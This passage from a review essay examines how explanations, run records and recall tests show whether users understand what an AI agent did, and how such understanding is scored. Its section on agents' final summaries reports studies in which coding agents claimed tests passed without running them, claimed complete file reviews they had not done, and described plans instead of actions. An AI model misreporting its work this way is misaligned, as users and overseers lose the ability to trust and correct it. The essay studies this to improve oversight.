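The awareness scores followed a different pattern. Level 2 scores, which a stated reason should affect most, did not differ significantly between the groups. The group that saw the report's age had the highest level 1 scores, significantly higher than those of the group that saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues suspect that these people monitored their surroundings more closely because they were neglecting the route decisions. The researchers had predicted that the report's age would reduce level 3 scores, but these scores rose with each added piece of information. The linear trend was significant (p = .041), but individual scores varied so much that the overall difference between the groups was just short of significant.

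The people who caught the most bad suggestions did not have the highest awareness scores at levels 1 and 3. One reason may be that the level 1 questions were about the city rather than the agent. Sanneman and Shah treat awareness of the AI's behavior as only part of a person's situation awareness, and a question about a pedestrian tests the rest. The group that judged the agent best also gave it the lowest trust ratings, significantly below those of the group that saw the report's age. Choosing a display by trust ratings alone would therefore have ruled out the one that best helped people judge the agent.

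In the second experiment, another 60 people saw events on both the original route and the proposed detour, and RoboLeader's reasons were longer and explained how it had weighed each event. Participants accepted an average of 1.00 bad suggestions with no reasons, 0.90 with reasons, and 1.50 with both reasons and the report's age, but the differences were not significant. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) found that access to the agent's reasoning did not improve situation awareness in this setting either.

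Participants with the richer map also rejected more of RoboLeader's good suggestions, an average of 3.1 to 3.8 out of 12, compared with about one in the first experiment. Their total scores for route decisions were lower too, at 13.2 to 13.4 out of 18, compared with 14.1 to 15.7 before. The extra information seems to have made people more skeptical of the agent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The comparison is not randomized, because the two experiments had separate participants, but the drop in accepted advice is large.

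Some people were also better at keeping track than others, whatever the agent displayed. In the first experiment, scores on a test of comparing rotated cubes accounted for 13% of the variation in level 1 scores and 11% of the variation in level 2 scores. When each group contains different people, as in this experiment, researchers can mistake such a difference for an effect of the explanation unless the groups are large or well matched.

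### Studies that asked for ratings

*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, by Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, reports the largest of these experiments, which did not score awareness. The 180 participants, recruited online, defended cities from missiles in a simple game. Some missiles were harmless, and moving clouds hid part of the screen. An aiming agent could move the crosshair for the player, but it made the wrong choice 20% of the time.

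Daronnat and colleagues designed six visual explanations, two for each level of the SAT model. In each pair, a prescriptive explanation steered the player toward a choice, and a descriptive one gave information the player could use to decide. Each explanation went to a group of 30 people. Everyone played one session alone, one with the aiming agent, one with the explanation, and one with both. After each session, they rated their situation awareness on a three-item version of SART.

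The table measures performance with the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of threatening missiles that the player hit and the share of hits that were on threatening missiles. It shows how this score changed from playing alone to playing with only the explanation.

| Explanation | Level and type | Change in F1 score | Awareness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored shapes marking threats | 1, prescriptive | −0.04 | 77.78 |
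| Numbers giving target priority | 1, descriptive | +0.05 | 80.68 |
| Squares sized by priority | 2, prescriptive | +0.04 | 75.70 |
| Lines showing missile paths | 2, descriptive | +0.04 | 75.48 |
| Lines showing the agent's planned targets | 3, prescriptive | −0.08 | 79.88 |
| Graph of the team's performance | 3, descriptive | +0.01 | 82.02 |

The awareness ratings did not differ significantly between explanations, either with the aiming agent (p = .08) or without it (p = .26). The ratings also did not correspond to performance. People who saw the agent's planned targets performed worst but rated their awareness higher than people who saw the missile paths, whose performance improved.

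Daronnat and colleagues conclude that level 1 explanations led to better performance. The table doesn't support this as a general rule, because one level 1 explanation came with the largest gain and the other with a loss. Their discussion favors prescriptive explanations at one point and descriptive ones at another. The results somewhat favor descriptive explanations, which came with gains at all three levels, though the gain at level 3 was tiny. The level labels are also debatable. For example, a graph of the team's performance is labeled level 3, although it mostly describes the present and the recent past. The study had no scored questions, so we can't check whether any of the six explanations raised the level of awareness it was labeled with.

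In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) had 30 people diagnose anomalies with the help of an AI agent. Each person worked with an agent of high, medium or low accuracy and completed two sessions, one with explanations for the agent's recommendations and one without. With explanations, participants performed better on a measure based on correct diagnoses and time taken, and they reported more situation awareness, trust and confidence.

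The performance gain is objective, but the awareness gain comes from a survey, and solving more problems may itself have made people feel better informed. The agent's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence but had no significant effect on trust or awareness ratings. With 30 people spread over three groups, the study is too small to establish that people trust an inaccurate agent as much as an accurate one, which would be worrying if true.

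### Which awareness improved, and at what cost

The best evidence that explanations help is for level 2. People who saw how the Minecraft robot chose its actions could answer more questions about its decision rules. The RoboLeader experiment found no such gain from a stated reason, but its level 2 questions were about the participants' own route choices, and the commander's messages had already given everyone the facts. An explanation can only raise scores on questions that people couldn't otherwise answer. There is less evidence for level 3. One study found a gain from the decision trees, and another found an upward trend.

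Explanations did little to improve level 1 awareness in the Minecraft study, but participants were watching the robot's actions as they happened. The freelancer has stopped watching, so even a plain list of actions could raise their level 1 awareness a lot. The experiments don't test this, because they all measured awareness during the task or collected ratings of it after a session, and none had people recount a finished run.

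The Minecraft novices worked faster when given a short phrase as an explanation, whereas any explanation slowed the experts down. Experienced users of AI agents may still need explanations, because the experts' robot was cooperative and predictable, and speed was the only measure of success. If an expert takes an extra minute to read an explanation and finds a deleted credit note, the minute was well spent, but it would count as a loss in a test that measures only speed.

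Some explanations slowed people down or worsened their judgment, but neither Paleja and colleagues nor Wright and colleagues found a significant difference in overall workload ratings between explanations. A designer who relies on users to complain about overload may therefore miss these problems. Detail can also worsen decisions without slowing them. In the first RoboLeader experiment, people who saw the report's age took about as long to decide as the others, but accepted more bad advice than those who saw only the reason.

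### From scripted robots to language models

The decision tree on the screen in the Minecraft experiment was the program that chose the robot's actions, so the explanation was complete and correct. A language-model agent can't easily match this because it has no small tree to display. It can write a reason for deleting a file, but the reason may be incomplete or wrong, as with the agent that named a large latte and added a medium one. Paleja and colleagues' level 2 result therefore shows what people can learn from a true explanation, but it may not hold for one that is only plausible.

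Research on language models has begun to cover parts of this problem. Liang and colleagues studied people using agents, but did not compare awareness scores with and without an explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study by Xuhai Xu and colleagues that compared types of explanation, including ones from a large language model. The AI in that study helped diagnose skin conditions but carried out no tasks of its own. Nonexperts judged whether images of moles showed cancer, and every type of explanation made them more accurate, largely because they tended to defer to the AI. The language model's explanations were especially persuasive.

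This deference would also distort an awareness test. If every explanation in the test is true, a user who believes whatever the agent writes will score as well as one who checks it against the record. Anyone repeating the Minecraft study with a language-model agent would need to include some runs where the explanation is wrong.

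## Preparing the record that answers are scored against

A researcher needs a checked list of what the agent did, called a reference list, to score a user's account of a run or to know that an explanation was wrong. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to clean up a customer spreadsheet and share a summary with the team, and the agent takes ten steps. The examples below use this run.

| Step | What the agent did | Consequential? |
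|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the file | |
| 2 | Read the columns | |
| 3 | Removed duplicate rows | |
| 4 | Deleted 12 rows lacking a postcode | Yes |
| 5 | Reformatted the dates | |
| 6 | Installed a package (ready-made code from elsewhere) | Yes |
| 7 | Drew a chart | |
| 8 | Wrote a summary | |
| 9 | Emailed the summary to three people | Yes |
| 10 | Left a weekly scheduled task on the computer | Yes |

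The record of such a run might contain sixty commands and their results. Someone has to condense those into ten lines, and their choices affect every score.

### Why the agent's summary cannot serve as the key

Agents usually end a run with a message describing what they did. This message is a poor answer key, though it is short and already divided into steps, because users who had read it could get full marks by repeating it, even where it was wrong or incomplete.

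Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with their tool calls in 5,851 sessions between real developers and coding agents. The sessions, from the public SWE-chat collection, contained 355,942 tool calls, which are the individual commands an agent uses to read a file, edit it or run a program. On average, the final message referred to 9.4% of the session's tool calls. A language model that saw only this message and had to list the kinds of action behind it scored an average F1 of 0.202, where 1 would mean it listed the right number of actions of every kind.

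These figures make the summaries look worse than they are, because the 9.4% largely reflects how short the summaries are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim in a summary to at most one tool call. The median session had 59 calls and the median summary made four claims, which can cover at most 7% of 59 calls even if all four are true. If an agent needed fifteen calls to remove the duplicates, a sentence about removing them would count as mentioning one call and omitting fourteen.

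Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, avoided this problem by writing 4,799 questions about failures, progress, risks and decisions in 37 coding tasks and having the same language model answer them from different material. It got 52.0% right from the agent's reports, 73.6% from everything displayed in the terminal, and 92.7% from the full record. The reports often mentioned an event but gave too little detail to answer a question about it. The readers were models, so the results show what the material contains, not what a person would take from it. An answer key depends on what the material contains, and even a complete copy of the screen leaves out too much to build one from.

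Summaries can also be false. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from SWE-chat and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They found a separate set of cases through users' complaints. In one of these, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the folder held 10. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them.

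In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files and report the scope of their review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent read nothing from at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

A summary may also describe the plan instead of the run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had planned. To test whether the final reports drifted back toward the plan, they reduced the report (R), the plan (P) and the log of tool calls (L) to sequences of six broad kinds of action, and calculated

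repair = [LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)] / |R|

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both, and |R| is the length of the report's sequence. A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did. The median was zero across 2,327 sessions, but the value rose as agents departed further from their plans (Spearman's ρ = .548).

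Part of this correlation is built into the formula. The value can be positive only if the agent departs from its plan, because when it carries out the whole plan in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log. The result is still a good reason to check summaries for planned steps that never happened. If our agent planned to look up the missing postcodes but deleted the rows instead, it might still write that it had "resolved" them.

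All four studies used coding agents or similar file-review tasks, and two drew on the same collection of sessions. The rates may well differ for an agent that works on spreadsheets, but even one wrong claim is enough to make a ten-item answer key unreliable.

### Collecting the evidence

The reference list should start from the tool calls, each paired with its result. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, treat a call without a confirmed result as proof only of an attempt. By this rule, step 9 belongs on the list as a sent email only if the mail program confirmed that it was sent. Smyth and colleagues similarly count a file as read only if a tool returned at least one line that appears in no other file, because a filename in a command doesn't show that the agent saw the contents.

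A log of tool calls can miss some of what an agent did. *AgentSight* (2025) points out that application-level tracing tools cannot record what happens outside the agent's own process. If our agent launches a script that removes duplicates and also drops the rows without a postcode, the log may show the command but not the deletions. Step 10 is harder still to record, because the scheduled task does its work days after the run has ended. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier tracing tools fail to connect such delayed actions to the exchange with the language model that caused them. It presents a tool that labels files and network connections inside the operating system so that an investigator can trace later actions back to that exchange.

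A user study can often use a simpler method. The researcher runs the agent on a dedicated computer with a test email account, then compares the state of both before and after the run. The comparison should cover files, installed software, settings, scheduled tasks and sent mail. Comparing the two versions of the spreadsheet row by row would reveal the 12 missing customers even if no command mentioned them. These comparisons would not show that the agent read the columns, or that it made a change and later reversed it, so the researcher still needs the tool calls.

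### Merging commands into steps

An activity has no single correct number of steps. In *IBES*, a study of how people write instructions, participants divided one activity into an average of 4.6 parts when asked for coarse divisions and 12.0 when asked for fine ones. For a second activity, the averages were 6.1 and 18.1.

People largely agree on where the boundaries between activities fall, as *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* notes. In the usual test, viewers watch a film of, say, someone washing dishes and press a button whenever one meaningful activity ends and another begins. Those whose boundaries are closer to the group's remember the activity better. A researcher could have pilot users do the same with a recording of the agent's run, then divide the record at the boundaries most of them mark. This may work less well than it does for a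 film of dishwashing, because an agent's commands have few visible beginnings and endings.

Spreadsheet studies can use an existing rule for dividing an agent's work into steps. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pauses after each step. In an early trial, users found very fine steps verbose but struggled to verify steps that bundled many operations. The agent therefore ends a step when it changes data or formulas, or when it makes a decision that affects later steps, and groups the low-level operations within that step. Applied strictly, this rule would merge steps 1 and 2 of our example into step 3. Keeping them separate gives users credit for things anyone could guess, which is one reason to report the score for consequential steps on its own.

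Li, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Canonical Procedural Actions*, define a step by its immediate goal, its main output, the change it makes and the conditions it requires. The tool does not matter, so deleting rows with a script is the same step as deleting them by hand. They also record every decision to merge or split steps, and link each step to the events that support it. Anyone preparing a reference list would benefit from doing the same, because a reviewer can then question the decisions.

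Agreement between reviewers can't settle how detailed the list should be. Li and colleagues had two separate sessions of a language model label 32 customer-service runs using 24 kinds of step, and the labels overlapped by 0.982 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced all 24 labels with a single one, the overlap rose to 0.986, even though a single label can't distinguish one kind of step from another.

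The level of detail in the list changes users' scores. Suppose the manager says the agent opened the file, removed duplicates, reformatted the dates, drew a chart, wrote a summary and emailed it. The table shows how this one account scores against four accurate versions of the list.

| Version of the reference list | Steps recalled | Consequential steps recalled |
|---|---|---|
| The original ten steps | 6 of 10 (60%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
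| Steps 3, 4 and 5 merged into "cleaned the data" | 5 of 8 (63%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Step 4 split into 12 separate deletions | 6 of 21 (29%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| Step 5 split into four date columns | 9 of 13 (69%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Step recall ranges from 29% to 69%, although the manager knows the same things each time. Splitting a step raises the score if the user remembers it and lowers the score if they missed it. The merged list is the most misleading. It barely changes overall recall, but it doubles the score for consequential steps by giving the manager credit for recalling a deletion they never mentioned. A consequential step should therefore never share a line with an ordinary one.

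Scores for machine-written text have the same weakness. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore, which measures how much of a text is factually supported, depends on the method used to split the text into claims.

Using the same list for every group in a study removes much of the problem, but the list can still favor one explanation. If one explanation describes four date columns separately and another covers dates in a single line, a list with four date steps gives the first an advantage. The researcher should finalize the list before writing the explanations, or at least without looking at them.

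### Marking the consequential steps

The researcher should also mark the consequential steps before seeing any answers, to avoid marking whatever users happened to miss. One criterion is whether anyone can undo the step. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility. It counts an action as exactly undoable only if a full copy of the earlier state exists, the copy can be restored without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The email in step 9 fails the last condition, so it can't be undone exactly even with a backup.

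Step 4 shows why the researcher should judge consequences at the end of the run. With a saved copy of the spreadsheet, the manager could restore the 12 rows in a minute. But after step 9, three people have a summary that leaves those customers out, and restoring the rows would not correct the summary.

A test of reversibility alone might not flag steps 6 and 10, since a manager who knows about them can easily uninstall the package and cancel the scheduled task. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) adds two criteria: whether an action reaches other people or shared data, and whether it grants lasting access or otherwise expands what someone can do. The package puts outside code on the computer, and the scheduled task lets the work continue every week without a new request.

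*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) groups actions across different tools into simpler categories such as delete, send, spend and execute, which are useful for a first pass. These categories would flag both step 3 and step 4, because both delete rows. Step 3 is unmarked here because it removed only exact copies, which contain no extra information. If the agent had treated two customers with the same name as duplicates, step 3 would be marked as consequential.

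Users' concerns are a useful check on these judgments. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with an agent. When the task was sending an email to a professor, the students rated their trust at 3.10 out of 5 on average, and their wish to approve the action first was the strongest of any task, at 4.65. They did not react the same way to checking an assignment before submission, although the stakes were higher. Only one task involved sending anything, so the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of having an audience. Users also can't worry about a scheduled task they have never noticed, so their concerns can add steps to the list of consequential ones but shouldn't remove any.

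Even with written criteria, reviewers may disagree. In *Can You Undo It?*, one of the two authors reviewed the draft classes of 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The reviewed class matched the draft for only 75 tools and was higher for most of the others, partly because of different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders would see the change. Reviewers of a single run have an easier job, since they can check whether a backup existed and who received an email.

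### Having two people check the list

AgentMonBench, the benchmark that Sun and colleagues built, shows what careful checking involves. It tests AI monitors, which are language models that look for an agent's consequential decisions and cite the evidence for them. It does not test people, so its scores reveal nothing about what a user would notice. Its answer keys are relevant here because they had to meet the same need, and Sun and colleagues built them in three ways:

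- **Omitted requirements.** They deleted 484 requirements from the documents for 100 software tasks, and recorded where the existing code still implemented each one. A monitor has to spot the choices that the shortened document leaves open.
- **Silent changes to code.** They made 500 small changes that contradicted a task's documentation, five in each of 100 tasks. The existing tests had to keep passing after each change, while a new test written for that behavior had to pass before it and fail after it.
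- **Later user complaints.** They took 100 real sessions from SWE-chat in which the user objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data. The key describes the decision behind the objection and cites one or two pieces of evidence from before the complaint, which the monitor doesn't see.

A second reviewer then assessed the items without seeing the first reviewer's labels. The two agreed on 92.4% of the omitted requirements, 93.6% of the code changes and 93.0% of the complaint sessions. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. They are high, but if reviewers had an independent 7% chance of disagreeing about each step, about half of all ten-step lists would contain at least one disputed step. A dispute over one of the four consequential steps could move a user's score on those steps by 25 percentage points.

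Of the three methods, silent changes give the most certain answer key, because the researchers made each change themselves and had a test to prove it. Complaints come from real work, but they reveal only decisions that a user noticed and disliked. An answer key built from complaints would omit the weekly scheduled task until somebody discovered it.

Models drafted much of the material, and how much human reviewers had to correct depended on the method. Reviewers kept 97.2% of the drafts about code changes without altering their meaning, but only 66.5% of a model's accounts of where the code implemented an omitted requirement. They kept the model's choice of evidence in 64% of the complaint sessions. In an ordinary run, as in a complaint session, nobody has planted the answer in advance, so a researcher should expect to correct a model's draft of the reference list heavily.

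Using a model as the second checker is also risky. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a model's labels with a human coder's on 99 claims from agents' reports. The model labeled 67% of the claims as supported by the log, and the human coder labeled 36% as supported. Agreement was so poor (Cohen's κ = .185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) that they drew no conclusions from the model's labels.

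Yang and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, caught 60% of unfaithful claims when they simply asked it to look for them, and 87% when they gave it their list of typical errors. A model can therefore help find steps that both reviewers overlooked. But the reviewers should first go through the full record separately, without the agent's summary, and decide which steps to list and which to mark as consequential. They can then settle disagreements by going back to the record, and drop or reword any step that the evidence doesn't establish.

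## Asking users to recount the agent's steps

The simplest test is to close the record, ask the user what the agent did, and compare the answer with the reference list. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) lists this method, under the names "self-explanation" and "teach-back", among the ways to find out how someone understands a system. The instruction can be short. After three games involving an AI agent, *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) asked participants to describe the steps in the agent's approach in a few sentences, in as much detail as possible.

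An open request like this gives users no hints, so it shows whether they remember a step, such as a deletion, on their own. But users also decide what to mention and how precisely, so they may leave out a step they remember because it seemed too trivial.

### Step recall and step precision

A rater splits the account into separate items and matches each one to a step on the reference list, or marks it as false. If the list has N steps and the user reports R items, C of which match different steps on the list, then

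step recall = C / N

step precision = C / R

Suppose the sales manager says that the agent opened the file, fixed the dates, removed duplicates, saved a backup, drew a chart, wrote a summary and emailed it. Six of these seven items are real (steps 1, 5, 3, 7, 8 and 9, in that order), but the agent never saved a backup. Step recall is 6/10 (60%) and step precision is 6/7 (86%). The manager mentioned only one of the four consequential steps, the email, so recall for those is 25%.

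The overall scores look respectable, but the manager doesn't know that 12 customers are gone, that the computer has new software on it, or that the agent's task will run again next week. Every false item also lowers precision equally. The imaginary backup lowers the manager's precision by 14 percentage points, the same as an imaginary font change would, although someone who believes there is a backup may see no urgency in checking the file.

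Memory researchers use the same two measures, which Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) call input-bound and output-bound. In their example, someone sees 50 words and reports 40, of which 36 are right. That person has recalled 72% of the words they saw, and 90% of the words they reported are correct. Precision is usually high in free accounts, even when people have forgotten a lot, because they leave out what they are unsure of.

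Precision stays high even in experiments meant to produce false memories. People study a list of related words, such as "thread", "pin", "eye" and "sew", and often recall a word that wasn't on it, such as "needle". Across 108 such studies, Koriat and colleagues found that people recalled half of the listed words on average, and that 89% of what they reported was correct. But they also reported the unlisted word 34% of the time. So even when precision is high, many users can still share a false belief about one step. If a researcher can predict a tempting false step, such as the backup, it is worth counting how many users report it.

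The instructions affect both scores. *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) describes earlier experiments in which participants could skip questions, and might gain 25 cents for each correct answer and lose the same amount for each wrong one. The option to skip made their answers more accurate but reduced the number of correct ones. Both effects were stronger when the penalty was ten times the bonus. Users told to "list everything you can think of" may likewise score differently from equally knowledgeable users told to "list only what you are sure of", so every group in a study needs the same wording.

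### Scoring the order

Kendall's tau measures whether the user has the steps in the right order. The rater takes every pair of correctly recalled steps and counts the pairs that the user put the wrong way round. *Neural Sentence Ordering Based on Constraint Graphs* (2021) gives the formula for n items with I inverted pairs:

τ = 1 − 2I / [n(n − 1)/2]

A score of 1 means a perfect order and −1 a completely reversed one. The manager's six real steps form 15 pairs. The manager reversed only one pair, by putting the dates before the duplicates, so τ = 1 − 2/15 = 13/15, or about 0.87. The score excludes the false backup because it has no place in the true order.

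Lapata's *Automatic Evaluation of Information Ordering* proposed tau for judging the order of information in computer-generated text, and showed that it correlates reliably with human ratings and reading times. This suggests that tau captures how scrambled a sequence seems to people, but doesn't show that a high tau reflects a user's memory of an agent's run.

In the spreadsheet example, it doesn't. Someone who never saw the run could use common sense to put shuffled cards of the manager's six steps mostly in order. Opening the file comes first, cleaning comes before charting and summarizing, and the email comes last, which settles 13 of the 15 pairs. The person would have to guess only whether the duplicates or the dates came first, and whether the chart or the summary did. Random guesses would invert one of those two pairs on average, giving an average score of 13/15, the same as the manager's.

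People also rearrange what they remember to fit common sense. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, found that when a story described a familiar activity with some actions out of order, readers tended to recall the actions in their usual order. The informative pairs of steps are therefore those whose order someone who hadn't seen the run could not work out. Some of these matter in practice. For example, a manager who knows about both the deletion and the email, but thinks the email went out first, will wrongly believe that the team's summary covers every customer.

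Tau also doesn't account for omissions, so someone who recalls only two steps in the right order gets a perfect 1. *Acute effects of high-potency cannabis flower and cannabis concentrates* uses a scoring method that avoids this problem. Participants recalled the tasks from a test session in order, and received two points for each task in the correct sequence, one for a task slightly out of place and none for one completely out of sequence. The total depends on both how many tasks people recall and how well they order them, so it can't separate the two. Researchers can separate them by reporting tau next to the number of steps recalled.

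### Vague answers

Suppose the manager had said only that the agent opened the file, cleaned up the data, drew a chart, wrote a summary and emailed it. "Cleaned up the data" could cover removing the duplicates, deleting the rows without a postcode and reformatting the dates. A strict rater would credit none of these three steps, making recall 4 out of 10. A generous rater would credit all three, making recall 7 out of 10, even though the manager may not know about the deletion. The generous rule would also score this vague account higher than the manager's more detailed one.

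Users can answer like this without being evasive. Goldsmith and colleagues found that people choose how precise to be by weighing how informative an answer is against the risk of getting it wrong. They also cite a study by Fisher in which people described a filmed robbery. Accounts given 40 days later were as accurate as those given soon after the film, at about 90%, and contained as many statements, but two independent judges rated the later statements as coarser. *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* gives the example of a witness whose memory of a "green sport jacket" has weakened and who may report only a "jacket". A researcher who only counted true and false items would miss this loss of detail.

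A workable rule is to credit an item only if it identifies a single step. For a consequential step, the user should name both the action and what it affected, so "deleted some customers" counts but "tidied the rows" doesn't. If an item is true but too vague to match a step, scorers can leave it out of both scores and count it separately. An interviewer can also ask everyone the same neutral follow-up, such as "Can you be more specific?", and score the answers before and after it.

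### Plausible guesses

A user who knows what the agent was asked to do can guess much of the run. From the request to clean up a spreadsheet and share a summary, someone who saw none of the run might guess that the agent opened the file, removed duplicates, wrote a summary and emailed it. That guess has perfect precision and covers four of the ten steps, including one of the four consequential ones. The manager's account adds only the dates and the chart to it.

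Bower and colleagues showed that people widely share such expectations. When 33 students listed what people do in a restaurant, only 4 of the 730 actions they wrote down were unique to one student. In the memory experiments, readers confused actions in a story with unstated ones that the routine implied, and did so more after reading several stories about similar routines. But they remembered departures from the routine that affected the character's goal better than they remembered routine actions. Users may likewise remember a consequential step such as a clean-up deleting customers, since few people expect it, but only if they notice the deletion.

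Users may also guess at the ending of a run that stopped early. In *False Memories for Ending of Events*, people who watched videos that cut off just before an expected ending often recalled details from after the cut. The effect was weaker when they were tested in the same session instead of a week later, and it did not appear in a recognition test. If the agent drafted the email but failed to send it, some users might well report that it was sent. Asking them to recount the run in their own words would be a good way to find out.

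A researcher can measure guessing by giving a separate group the request, but not the run, and asking them to list what the agent probably did. Users who saw the run should have higher recall than this group's average. Sorting false items by their apparent source also helps. For a memory test about a story set at a festival, *Between the lines* uses three categories: inferences from what people know about such festivals, guesses prompted by the question, and details moved from another part of the story. The manager's backup belongs in the first category, because careful people usually make a copy before changing a file.

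### Agreement between raters

Two raters should score the accounts independently, ideally without knowing which explanation each user saw. For *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, four researchers worked in pairs with a set of 35 codes. Each pair independently coded at least 20% of the material, and because their agreement was high, one member coded the rest. With only ten steps to match, both raters can score every account, which is safer because the results depend heavily on four consequential steps.

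Hiding the groups from the raters may be difficult, because users who have just seen a diagram tend to borrow its labels. This shows the rater which group they were in and can also make their answers easier to match. Agreeing on a list of acceptable paraphrases in advance reduces the advantage in matching, but it doesn't hide the group.

Language models could do some of the scoring, but the published evidence for this is modest. In *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models*, Kleiman, Rader and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o score story recall by 28 people, half of them with mild cognitive impairment. Its scores correlated with those of human raters at about 0.65. *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments* reports consistency of 0.52 to 0.64 between human ratings and four models that compare the meaning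 of texts. Newer models may do better. Even a high correlation would not be enough, because a model's scores could correlate perfectly with the human raters' scores while giving every user credit for one extra step.

### The Trace2Flow study

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, used open-ended accounts from users to test whether a diagram of a finished run helps people understand it. Their system, Trace2Flow, has a chat view with a checklist of the main steps, a line showing the current activity, and the final result. After the run, a language model turns the record into a workflow diagram. Each box is an operation, and the lines show how data passes between operations. Users can click a box to see its inputs, settings and outputs, or to run that step again.

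Twenty regular users of AI agents completed 46 sessions, two or three each. Everyone used the chat view alone in at least one session and the chat view with the diagram in at least one other. Wu and colleagues replayed recorded runs instead of running the agent live, so everyone with the same task saw the same actions and the same error. Participants first read a workplace scenario and the prompt, then watched the run, judged whether the agent had completed the task, and explained their judgment. They then described the agent's main steps, its tools and the overall process, and rated their own understanding.

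| Measure | Chat view only | With the diagram | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step recall | 0.78 | 0.94 | Yes (p < .01) |
| Step precision | 0.95 | 0.98 | No |
| Tool recall | 0.66 | 0.84 | Yes (p < .05) |
| Tool precision | 0.79 | 0.89 | No |
| Process questions answered correctly | 0.57 | 0.82 | Yes (p < .05) |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.47 | Yes (p < .05) |
| Validation success | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | Yes (p < .05) |

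Wu and colleagues do not say whether the interface stayed open while participants answered, so the recall scores are hard to interpret. The score of 0.94 measures how well people can read steps off a diagram if the interface was open, or what they remembered shortly after looking at one if it was closed. The lower score for the chat view isn't enough to determine which. Its checklist also showed the main steps, but participants may not have consulted it, or it may have divided the run more coarsely than the answer key did.

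Some of the 0.78 may also come from participants guessing steps from the prompt, which they had read. The study had no group that saw only the prompt, so it can't show how much. Wu and colleagues also don't report how many raters scored the accounts or how well they agreed. Step precision was close to its maximum in both conditions, as the memory research would predict, so a difference between them would have been hard to detect.

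The self-ratings came after the accounts, which may matter because recounting something can change how confident people feel. In a similar test, *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compares programmers' descriptions of their software with the code they submitted. The programmers also rated their confidence before and after a systematic review of what they knew. The two ratings correlated at 0.70 among those who used Aporia, a tool that encourages reflection on design decisions, but at 0.26, which was not significant, among those who used the coding agent Claude Code. In the Claude Code group, confidence before the review was therefore a poor predictor of confidence after it.

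### Judging whether the run succeeded

Participants contributed only one or two yes-or-no judgments per condition, so Wu and colleagues analyzed the sessions individually with a logistic mixed-effects model. It has the form

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ · diagram + task + session number + participant

where p is the probability of a correct judgment and "diagram" is 1 if the participant had the diagram and 0 otherwise. The task and session terms adjust for difficulty and practice. The participant term, called a random intercept, allows some people to be better judges than others throughout.

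The estimate for β₁ was 2.62, with a standard error of 1.04. For the same person and task, the estimated odds of a correct judgment were about 14 times as high with the diagram, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 100 times. The study is good evidence that the diagram helped in these sessions, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who called all of them failures would have had perfect validation success. A diagram that only made people more suspicious would therefore also have raised their scores. Participants had to explain their judgments, which makes blind suspicion easier to spot, but the study would have needed runs without errors to measure how often the diagram leads people to reject good work.

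The benefit also varied between tasks.

| Task | Error | Chat view only | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen three CVs | The agent accepted a fictional place as a European location | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | The prompt mixed up where relevant and other articles should go | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List books | The prompt left out saving nonfiction to a third sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
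| Process customer reviews | The agent read the old reviews but didn't use them to filter out repeats | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

Half of the eight additional correct judgments came from the news task. Without it, the totals would be 6 of 17 with the chat view and 10 of 17 with the diagram. Participants could see the errors in the diagram's shape, as a wrong route in the news task and a missing branch in the book task. One participant saw boxes for updating the first and second sheets and concluded, "There should be a third branch." The diagram helped little with the CVs, because the lines between operations can't show whether a place exists.

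In the review task, a user could correctly report that the agent read the old reviews, classified the new ones and added them to the sheet, without realizing that it had ignored what it read. The diagram showed this as a missing connection, but four of the six people who had the diagram still got the judgment wrong. Asking users to recount the steps can miss this error because it tests whether they know which operations the agent performed, not how those operations were connected. To test whether users understand the connection, the researcher has to ask what the agent used the old reviews for.

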